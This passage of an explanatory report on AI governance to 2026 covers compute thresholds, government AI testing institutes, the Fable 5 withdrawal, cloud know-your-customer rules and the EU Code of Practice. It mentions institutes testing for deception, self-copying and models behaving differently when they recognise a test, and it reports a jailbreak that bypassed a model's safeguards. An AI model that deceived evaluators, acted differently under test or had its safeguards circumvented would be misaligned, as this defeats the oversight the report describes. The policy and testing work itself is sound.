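| Executive Order 14110, computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Binding law |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Binding law |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

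### How many models are above each line

In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶, and only a handful of models were thought to be above 10²⁵. A year later Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ and estimated that at least one, xAI's Grok 3, was above 10²⁶. No reliable count exists for late 2026 because most leading developers no longer publish the figures needed. Their flagship models have probably all passed 10²⁵ by a wide margin, and many have probably passed 10²⁶.

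The number of models above the thresholds will keep rising if the thresholds stay unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

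Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. Erben and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They thought a compute threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could examine each model properly.

### Better algorithms, later training and distillation

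A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace has held since October 2023, a developer could now match a model trained then with 10²⁶ operations by using about 5 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already described this problem and suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve on standard tests.

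But lowering the threshold would extend reporting duties to many more small companies, and it might not be necessary, because a capability that was alarming in 2023 may be less so once defenders have it too. Heim and Koessler conclude that there are good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Regulators therefore have to decide whether they want to cover models with a certain level of ability, which calls for a falling threshold, or the most advanced models of the day, which calls for a rising one.

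Another problem is that developers now do more of the important work after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because, they said, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeated it too often to measure each time. They did not expect the relationship between compute and risk to change abruptly. That September OpenAI released o1-preview, which does better on hard problems by using more compute while it answers. DeepSeek then spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

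Heim was also an author of Erben and colleagues' 2025 study for the Commission, which recommended counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the finished model. They recommended this partly because the EU's law already required a cumulative count, and they acknowledge that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Their broader count still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, so two models with the same training total can have very different abilities.

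Distillation is harder to deal with because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. Whether the small model crosses a threshold depends on whether the rules count the compute used to produce those outputs. Under the EU's law, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million.

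Rules like these can close known gaps, but Erben and colleagues warn that every definition encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but not its purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several such gaps but predicts that lawmakers will keep using compute, because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

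### Arbitrary numbers and the "initial filter"

Many critics objected to having a number at all. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10²⁶ turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* suggested thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that 166 experts surveyed in 2024 were divided on what role compute thresholds should play.

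Hooker is right that no experiment shows danger beginning at 10²⁶. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, gave a more modest reason for the threshold, writing that it excluded existing models, which had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities, according to the article on KSL. Setting the threshold at the limit of people's experience was sensible in 2023 and 2024, but that limit has since risen. By Wiener's reasoning, California should probably have chosen a higher number in 2025.

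Heim and Koessler's main reply to the critics is that a compute threshold should only be an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to reports, tests and closer scrutiny, and the results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare it with an EU law on online platforms, which requires extra risk assessments from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without assuming that harm begins at that number. They also stress that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A biased hiring tool, for example, can do harm even if it took little compute to train.

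This answers Horowitz well, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by the filter only has to do some paperwork and testing. Executive Order 14110 closely matched this kind of filter. The EU's law requires more, including measures to reduce risk, but it lets developers show that their model doesn't belong in the stricter group.

The argument that a compute threshold is only a first filter is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't flag them for closer examination. Better algorithms and distillation both make such models more likely. The EU can designate them individually, but California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone, so it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations even if tests show that the model is highly capable.

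## 2023 to 2026: government institutes that test AI models

Governments can use a compute threshold to learn that a powerful model is coming, but someone still has to test what the model can do. Until late 2023, developers and a few outside groups such as METR did this testing. Britain and the United States then announced their own testing institutes in the same week. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the British government's reasons. Developers followed no common standard when testing their own models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests for national security risks also draw on very sensitive knowledge, so only governments could run them.

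### Which proposals came before the decisions

| 2023 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April | Ian Hogarth publishes an essay on the AI race. The government announces a taskforce, with an initial £100 million. | Anthropic proposes more funding for AI testing at the standards agency NIST. |
| June | Leading developers promise the taskforce early access to models. The Tony Blair Institute proposes "Sentinel". Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair. | |
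| October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak says Britain will have an AI Safety Institute. | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| November | Britain hosts a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the institute. | The government announces an AI Safety Institute at NIST. |

Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the Financial Times that a few companies were racing to build "God-like AI" with very little oversight. The government announced its £100 million taskforce later the same month. The essay probably did not cause the taskforce, since governments rarely agree on that much money so quickly, but it may well explain why Sunak chose Hogarth to run it.

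Hogarth's arrival may have mattered more for its effect on what the taskforce became. The taskforce was also meant to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British AI capabilities. In November the department took over both jobs, and the research and testing team became a permanent institute with Hogarth still as chair.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, proposed Sentinel as a national laboratory for testing and controlling advanced AI. By then the taskforce had existed for nearly two months, and developers promised it access in the same week the proposal came out. The proposal therefore can't have led to the taskforce and is unlikely to have led to the promise. It could have influenced the decision to make the taskforce permanent, but the two designs differ a lot.

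| | Sentinel | The AI Safety Institute at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The "brain" of a British and later an international regulator | Not a regulator, with no responsibility for release decisions |
| Access to models | A pledge by companies, which could become a legal requirement | A pledge by companies |
| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point | £100 million at first, then the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if still needed |
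| Independence | Legal freedoms like those of ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research | Part of a government department |
| Research | Testing, and new kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control | Testing, and safety research that companies and universities neglect |

Sentinel and the institute share fairly general features: a public team of scientists, tests of the most capable models, and cooperation with other countries. The institute's remit leaves out Sentinel's more distinctive ideas, such as a route to becoming a regulator and a role in helping to coordinate a slowdown. The think tank probably strengthened the case for something ministers were already building. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan for government monitoring came early enough to have influenced the taskforce, but it ruled out the privileged access that became central to the institute. The government's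 own explanation was the release of ChatGPT, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding document.

In the United States, Anthropic's proposal came six months before the institute, so it could have had some influence. But NIST was already testing facial recognition systems, and Anthropic had asked for more money for the agency's AI work, not for a new body with access to unreleased models. Sunak had announced a body much closer to that description a few days before Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London announcing the American institute. The Americans therefore seem more likely to have taken the institute's form from the British example, although the two governments could have planned their institutes together.

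In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to work together. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes later tested several models jointly.

### How an institute tests a model

Testing starts with an agreement. The developer decides whether to share a model before release, and the two sides settle what the testers can see and what they must keep confidential. The British institute planned to cover four areas:

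- help with dangerous activities such as cyberattacks or making weapons
- harm to society, including biased outputs and psychological effects
- the strength of the model's safeguards
- loss of control, for instance through deception or self-copying

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, described methods much like those in Karnofsky's primer in an account of its first year. It asks models hundreds of quick automated questions at a time and runs controlled trials with people such as novices or computer science students. Specialists in a particular threat also work through realistic scenarios with the model.

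The institute tested 16 models in its first year. It can share its findings with the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), by Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The institute never certifies a model as safe, and the public sees only some of the results because many contain sensitive material.

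The AI Security Institute has published a comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking abilities may therefore have only about half a year before people can download a similar model, which nobody can then recall.

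### New names in 2025

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on security risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said that the team had "always focused" on these priorities and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That is only partly true, because the institute's 2023 remit included testing for bias and discrimination.

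In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, NIST told scientists working with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The two governments also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but the other members refused. The US then stayed out of the network's second and third joint tests.

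Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, argues that both bodies now look only at security risks. This seems overstated for the British body, which has since published a large study of how AI models persuade people and still studies whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. But it did drop bias and discrimination from its work, and no other government body has taken over testing frontier models for these problems.

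### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials began to talk about checking models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". A Just Security article by a writer who works for Mike Posner of New York University traces the comparison to earlier proposals by Posner and others. In May Trump called off the signing of a first draft hours before the ceremony, over concern that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

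He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop secret benchmarks for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.
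3. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.

The order describes all of this as voluntary and says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It allows agencies at most 30 days, which could still be more time than nonprofit testers usually had. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

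The order also moved the work towards the security agencies. It lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of the bodies to be consulted. The benchmarks cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control, both of which the British institute has tested for since its early days.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both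 models for everyone that evening.

The letter's legal basis is not public. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it most likely rested on the export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and had previously done this to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found this use of the law plausible but open to challenge. The law fits best when a company hands over the model's weights, whereas ordinary users only send questions to Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

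Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

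In the weeks before Fable's release, American officials, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released the model, it warned that narrower jailbreaks would probably exist. The tests therefore did not settle what to do when someone found one, and the government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

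On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts.

### Does this amount to licensing?

During the ban, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information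 about it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He sets out the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works on technology policy. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that once the government had shown it could shut down a company's best product within hours, no developer could treat an official request as optional. He worries that a president could secretly favour one company over another, or give one political party early access to a new model.

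The criticism doesn't come only from Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can delay a company's revenue can also demand concessions, including over what its models may output.

Conner is right about the pressure on companies, though one order and one request are limited evidence of a settled system. The ban lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited less than two weeks for approval. "Licensing" makes the arrangement sound better than it is in one respect, because a company applying for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and usually can appeal, but nobody has published criteria or an appeal process here. On the scale of adoption, early government testing is still a public pledge. The Commerce Department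 did enforce an export law against a named company, but no proposal for a testing institute had called for using the law in this way.

### Testing that depends on consent

The British institute, by contrast, has a clear public remit but no legal power to make a company share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament from three parties, says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The last could matter most, because finding a danger achieves little if the developer can ignore it.

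Governments had promised to change the institute's position. In 2024 the institute welcomed plans to give it a basis in law as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. The plan was modest, since it aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, stressed in a written answer, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. In November 2026 the institute still had no statutory powers.

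Voluntary testing has some advantages. A company may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish it, and may show them more than a law would require. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all let it test their models. The companies benefit too, because government specialists know things about weapons that company staff do not. But the institute can continue testing only while the companies find it useful. A developer with an embarrassing model or a tight release date has the most reason to refuse, and outside testing may be most valuable in those cases.

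Legal powers over a model's release would not guarantee good testing either, or give the public an independent account of what the model can do. The American centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that some of its staff had begun to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

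British testing also depends on the US government's consent. The June ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, so as written it applied to the British institute's staff, who had helped test Fable only weeks earlier. The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. A British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, much as the Sentinel proposal suggested requiring tests before companies supplied powerful models to governments. But most leading developers are in the US or China, and a British court could do little if the American government forbade a company to hand over its model.

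## 2021 to 2026: identity checks on cloud computing customers

Reporting duties and voluntary tests work only if developers come forward. But when a developer rents chips, its cloud provider has contracts and billing records, even if the developer reports nothing to the government. In 2023 Microsoft and several researchers proposed that providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. They called this a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, after the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. The US government had started work on a similar measure in January 2021, for a reason unrelated to AI.

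### An order against hackers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services made the hackers even harder to trace. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), does not mention AI.

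The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify their foreign customers' identities. The term covers rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would have to record each foreign customer's name, national identification number, address, payment and contact details, and the time and internet address of each login. Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts for foreigners who had repeatedly used American servers in cyberattacks, or for people in countries where many others had done so.

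Commerce missed the deadline by about two and a half years. It asked the public for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but did not propose a rule until January 2024.

### What Egan and Heim added

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of GovAI adapted the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting, which they thought would cost American providers business and push China to develop its own alternatives. They pointed out that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, because the provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can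 cut off access at any time.

The checks Egan and Heim proposed would apply only to customers near or above a threshold of total computation, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have met it in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's total without seeing its code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, with the identity checks completed before the customer crossed it.

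The cloud provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners (anyone who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25% of it), and ask what the computing power was for. The provider would keep these records itself and tell the government only about customers that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for much more computing power than the leading models needed.

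Under Egan and Heim's scheme, most refusals of service would depend on other rules. They wanted Commerce to require providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold computing power to anyone on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. The government could also order a provider to cut off a customer that had violated the scheme. If safety standards for developers became compulsory, providers could check that a customer met them before letting it train a model.

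A provider cannot easily tell what customers are using its chips for, however, because training a model and running a finished one for many users can both take a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim thought that the number of chips and the way they were connected would offer clues. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which they wrote with several other researchers, separates verifying a customer's identity from working out what kind of job the customer is running and measuring how much computation it uses. It also gives providers the wider role of protecting models from theft, keeping records for the government, verifying what customers are doing and helping to enforce the rules. The providers would need regulating too. Some of the largest, such as Google, develop frontier models on their own chips, so there is no outside customer to check.

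### The proposed rule of January 2024

Commerce's proposal combined duties from the 2021 order and Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) sets out which duties came from each order.

| Proposed duty or power | Source |
|---|---|
| Providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records | 2021 order |
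| Commerce can restrict or ban accounts linked to cyberattacks | 2021 order |
| Commerce can exempt providers that follow good security practices | 2021 order |
| Providers report foreign customers who train certain large AI models | 2023 order |
| Providers make their foreign resellers verify customers and report the same kind of training | 2023 order |

Each provider would write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. It would collect basic details from every new customer to determine which ones were foreign, but would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Commerce dropped national identification numbers from the required details because public comments persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

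The AI reports covered models that could help with cyberattacks, for instance by finding security flaws. A provider would have to report a deal with a foreign customer if it had "knowledge" that the deal could result in the training of such a model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out. Commerce planned to decide later which technical features would bring a model under the rule. Until then, the 2023 order's figure of 10²⁶ operations served as a stopgap.

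### A foreign firm rents 10,000 chips

Suppose that Merlion Models, an invented company in Singapore, wants to rent 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American provider for 150 days. On the assumptions Jack Clark used in 2024, this would cost $72 million and allow just over 10²⁶ operations. An investor in Shanghai owns 30% of Merlion. Under the 2024 proposal, the case would go as follows:

1. The provider collects Merlion's name, address, payment source, contact details and internet addresses, as the 2021 order intended.
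2. It verifies the identities of Merlion and the investor, whose share is above 25%. This also comes from the 2021 order.
3. An order for 10,000 chips for five months very probably means that Merlion is training a large model. Under the 2023 order, the provider reports the company's identity and the training run to Commerce.
4. Merlion trains its model. Commerce could use its powers under the 2021 order to stop this only if it found a link to cyberattacks, either by Merlion or by a significant number of people in Singapore.

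If Merlion bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would do the checks and send its report to the American provider, which would pass it on to Commerce. The provider would have to stop supplying a reseller that refused to do this.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have required the provider to check Merlion more thoroughly, including its directors and its reasons for needing the chips, but to report it only if its links to China or some other feature made it high-risk. The scheme could also have covered an American company placing the same order, whereas Commerce sought information only about foreign customers.

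Merlion could have avoided the rule proposed in 2024 by renting from a Malaysian company that owned its own chips. The rule did not even cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

Most of the companies and groups that commented in 2021 expected the checks to be expensive. Providers at the time usually asked for little more than an email address and a payment method. Some commenters thought skilled hackers would evade the checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US. Commerce responded by letting each provider design its own programme and apply for an exemption.

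The privacy objection also dates from January 2021, when the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users. Other commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions in those laws. That reply addresses whether collecting the information would be legal, but not the broader civil liberties concern that someone renting a small server for a website would have to hand over personal details because a few other customers are hackers.

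Egan and Heim had a better answer to the privacy objection, at least for their own scheme. Only a few very large customers would face the checks, most of them companies that had already given their banks the same information, and providers would not look at anyone's code or data. Commerce could not have used this answer, because a hacker may need only one cheap server, so a high threshold would miss nearly all hackers. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two schemes, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold, but the light checks would bring back much of the privacy problem.

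A threshold also encourages evasion. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums. Developers could divide a training run among several providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about suspicious orders, although competition law might restrict this. They also expected few customers to be near the threshold, since most use either far less computing power or far more. That expectation was reasonable in 2023, when training worked best on one large, closely connected cluster.

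Egan and Heim accepted that identity checks could eventually drive customers abroad if only the US required them. They wanted the US to persuade its allies to adopt similar rules, threatening to withhold chips only as a last resort.

### From identity checks to export licences

Nearly six years after Trump's 2021 order, Commerce had not finished the rule requiring identity checks. When Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, the AI reports and the reseller duties lost their legal basis. His 2021 order survived, so Commerce could still require identity checks. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists that order among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks.

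Officials and legislators had meanwhile turned to export controls. Commerce had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The AI Diffusion Framework, a short-lived Biden administration export rule, weakened that position by telling companies to treat some requests for help with training advanced models as a "red flag", according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. In January 2026, Commerce began to consider licences for sales of some advanced chips to China, but only if exporters met conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

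Congress was also trying to close this gap. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, but it had not become law by November. In June two other House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

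The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

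The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At Clark's 40% efficiency, 750 chips would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers with far less computing power than frontier developers.

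Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. This prevents an operator from presenting a large cluster as several smaller ones, but a customer could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unrelated operators.

If Merlion rented its 10,000 chips in Malaysia, it would use more than 13 times the threshold. The data centre would need a licence if Merlion's ultimate parent were Chinese, but probably not if a Chinese investor owned just 30% of Merlion. If Merlion rented chips that had never left the US, the rule would not seem to apply, because it controls exports and transfers abroad. The 2024 proposal would have covered that case.

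### How much the researchers shaped the rules

The idea of checking cloud customers' identities predates Egan and Heim's paper. Trump's order came nearly three years earlier, and Egan and Heim suggested using it as a legal basis. Microsoft had also called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI customers before they did.

They had a better chance of influencing the AI reports, which were new in October 2023. But their paper came out the same month as Biden's order, probably too late to affect it unless officials had seen a draft. RAND staff are a more likely source because they had a documented role in drafting that part of the order, though there is no evidence that they wrote this clause.

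Egan and Heim's paper and Commerce's 2024 proposal define a beneficial owner in the same way, including the 25% share. This doesn't show that Commerce drew on the paper, because Egan and Heim took their definition from a US Treasury rule on company ownership, and Commerce could have done the same. The proposal also left out the most distinctive parts of their scheme, including a compute threshold for identity checks, high-risk profiles and checks on American customers.

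The November 2026 rule looks more influenced by their paper, since it sets a threshold for computing power and closes the gap they described. But a member of Congress had introduced a bill against remote access in July 2023, before the paper, and they had wanted restrictions only on companies on the Entity List. The immediate pressure probably came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before the rule came out, the treasury secretary said that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen that happen with a rule from the bureau, Stan (2026) reports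 in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

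## 2024 to 2026: researchers and nonprofits in the writing of the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission asked 13 outside experts to write the detailed text for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Some of these experts had already proposed rules of this kind. In the US, the Commerce Department wrote its own cloud rules, and researchers such as Egan and Heim could only publish papers and hope that officials read them.

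### What the Code does in law

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties of providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but does not specify which risks count, how thorough the tests should be or who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies those details. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

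Signing is voluntary. Until the EU has formal technical standards, a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission another way. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no new legal duties.

Regulators will assume that a provider following the Code meets the law's requirements, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission can still find fault with a company that has followed the Code.

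### The people who held the pen

About 1,000 people joined the opening session online on 30 September 2024, Euronews (2024) reported. They came from AI developers, companies that build on their models, universities and civil society. Participants joined one or more of four working groups and commented on each draft in writing. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

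Nine of the 13 experts ran the three groups that wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
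| Governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Markus Anderljung, GovAI; Anka Reuel, Stanford University |

Anderljung and Bengio had recommended rules of this kind before they helped write the Code. Anderljung had led *Frontier AI Regulation*, and both had co-written, with Shevlane and others, the 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks.

The chairs and vice-chairs decided how to handle the comments, and participants had no vote on the wording. But these experts could not go beyond the AI Act, and the Commission and member states had to assess the finished Code before companies could rely on it. The experts also needed companies to sign, because a strict text that every leading developer refused would have achieved little. Companies therefore had considerable bargaining power without drafting any of the text. In a closing statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's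 *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Outside evaluation, from the drafts to the final text

Researchers had wanted outside testing for years, but it had depended on each developer's goodwill. The code's first draft asked companies to let independent experts assess their models but left much of the detail to the companies. By the third draft, the chapter had 16 commitments, according to the European Commission, including one to obtain outside assessments before release.

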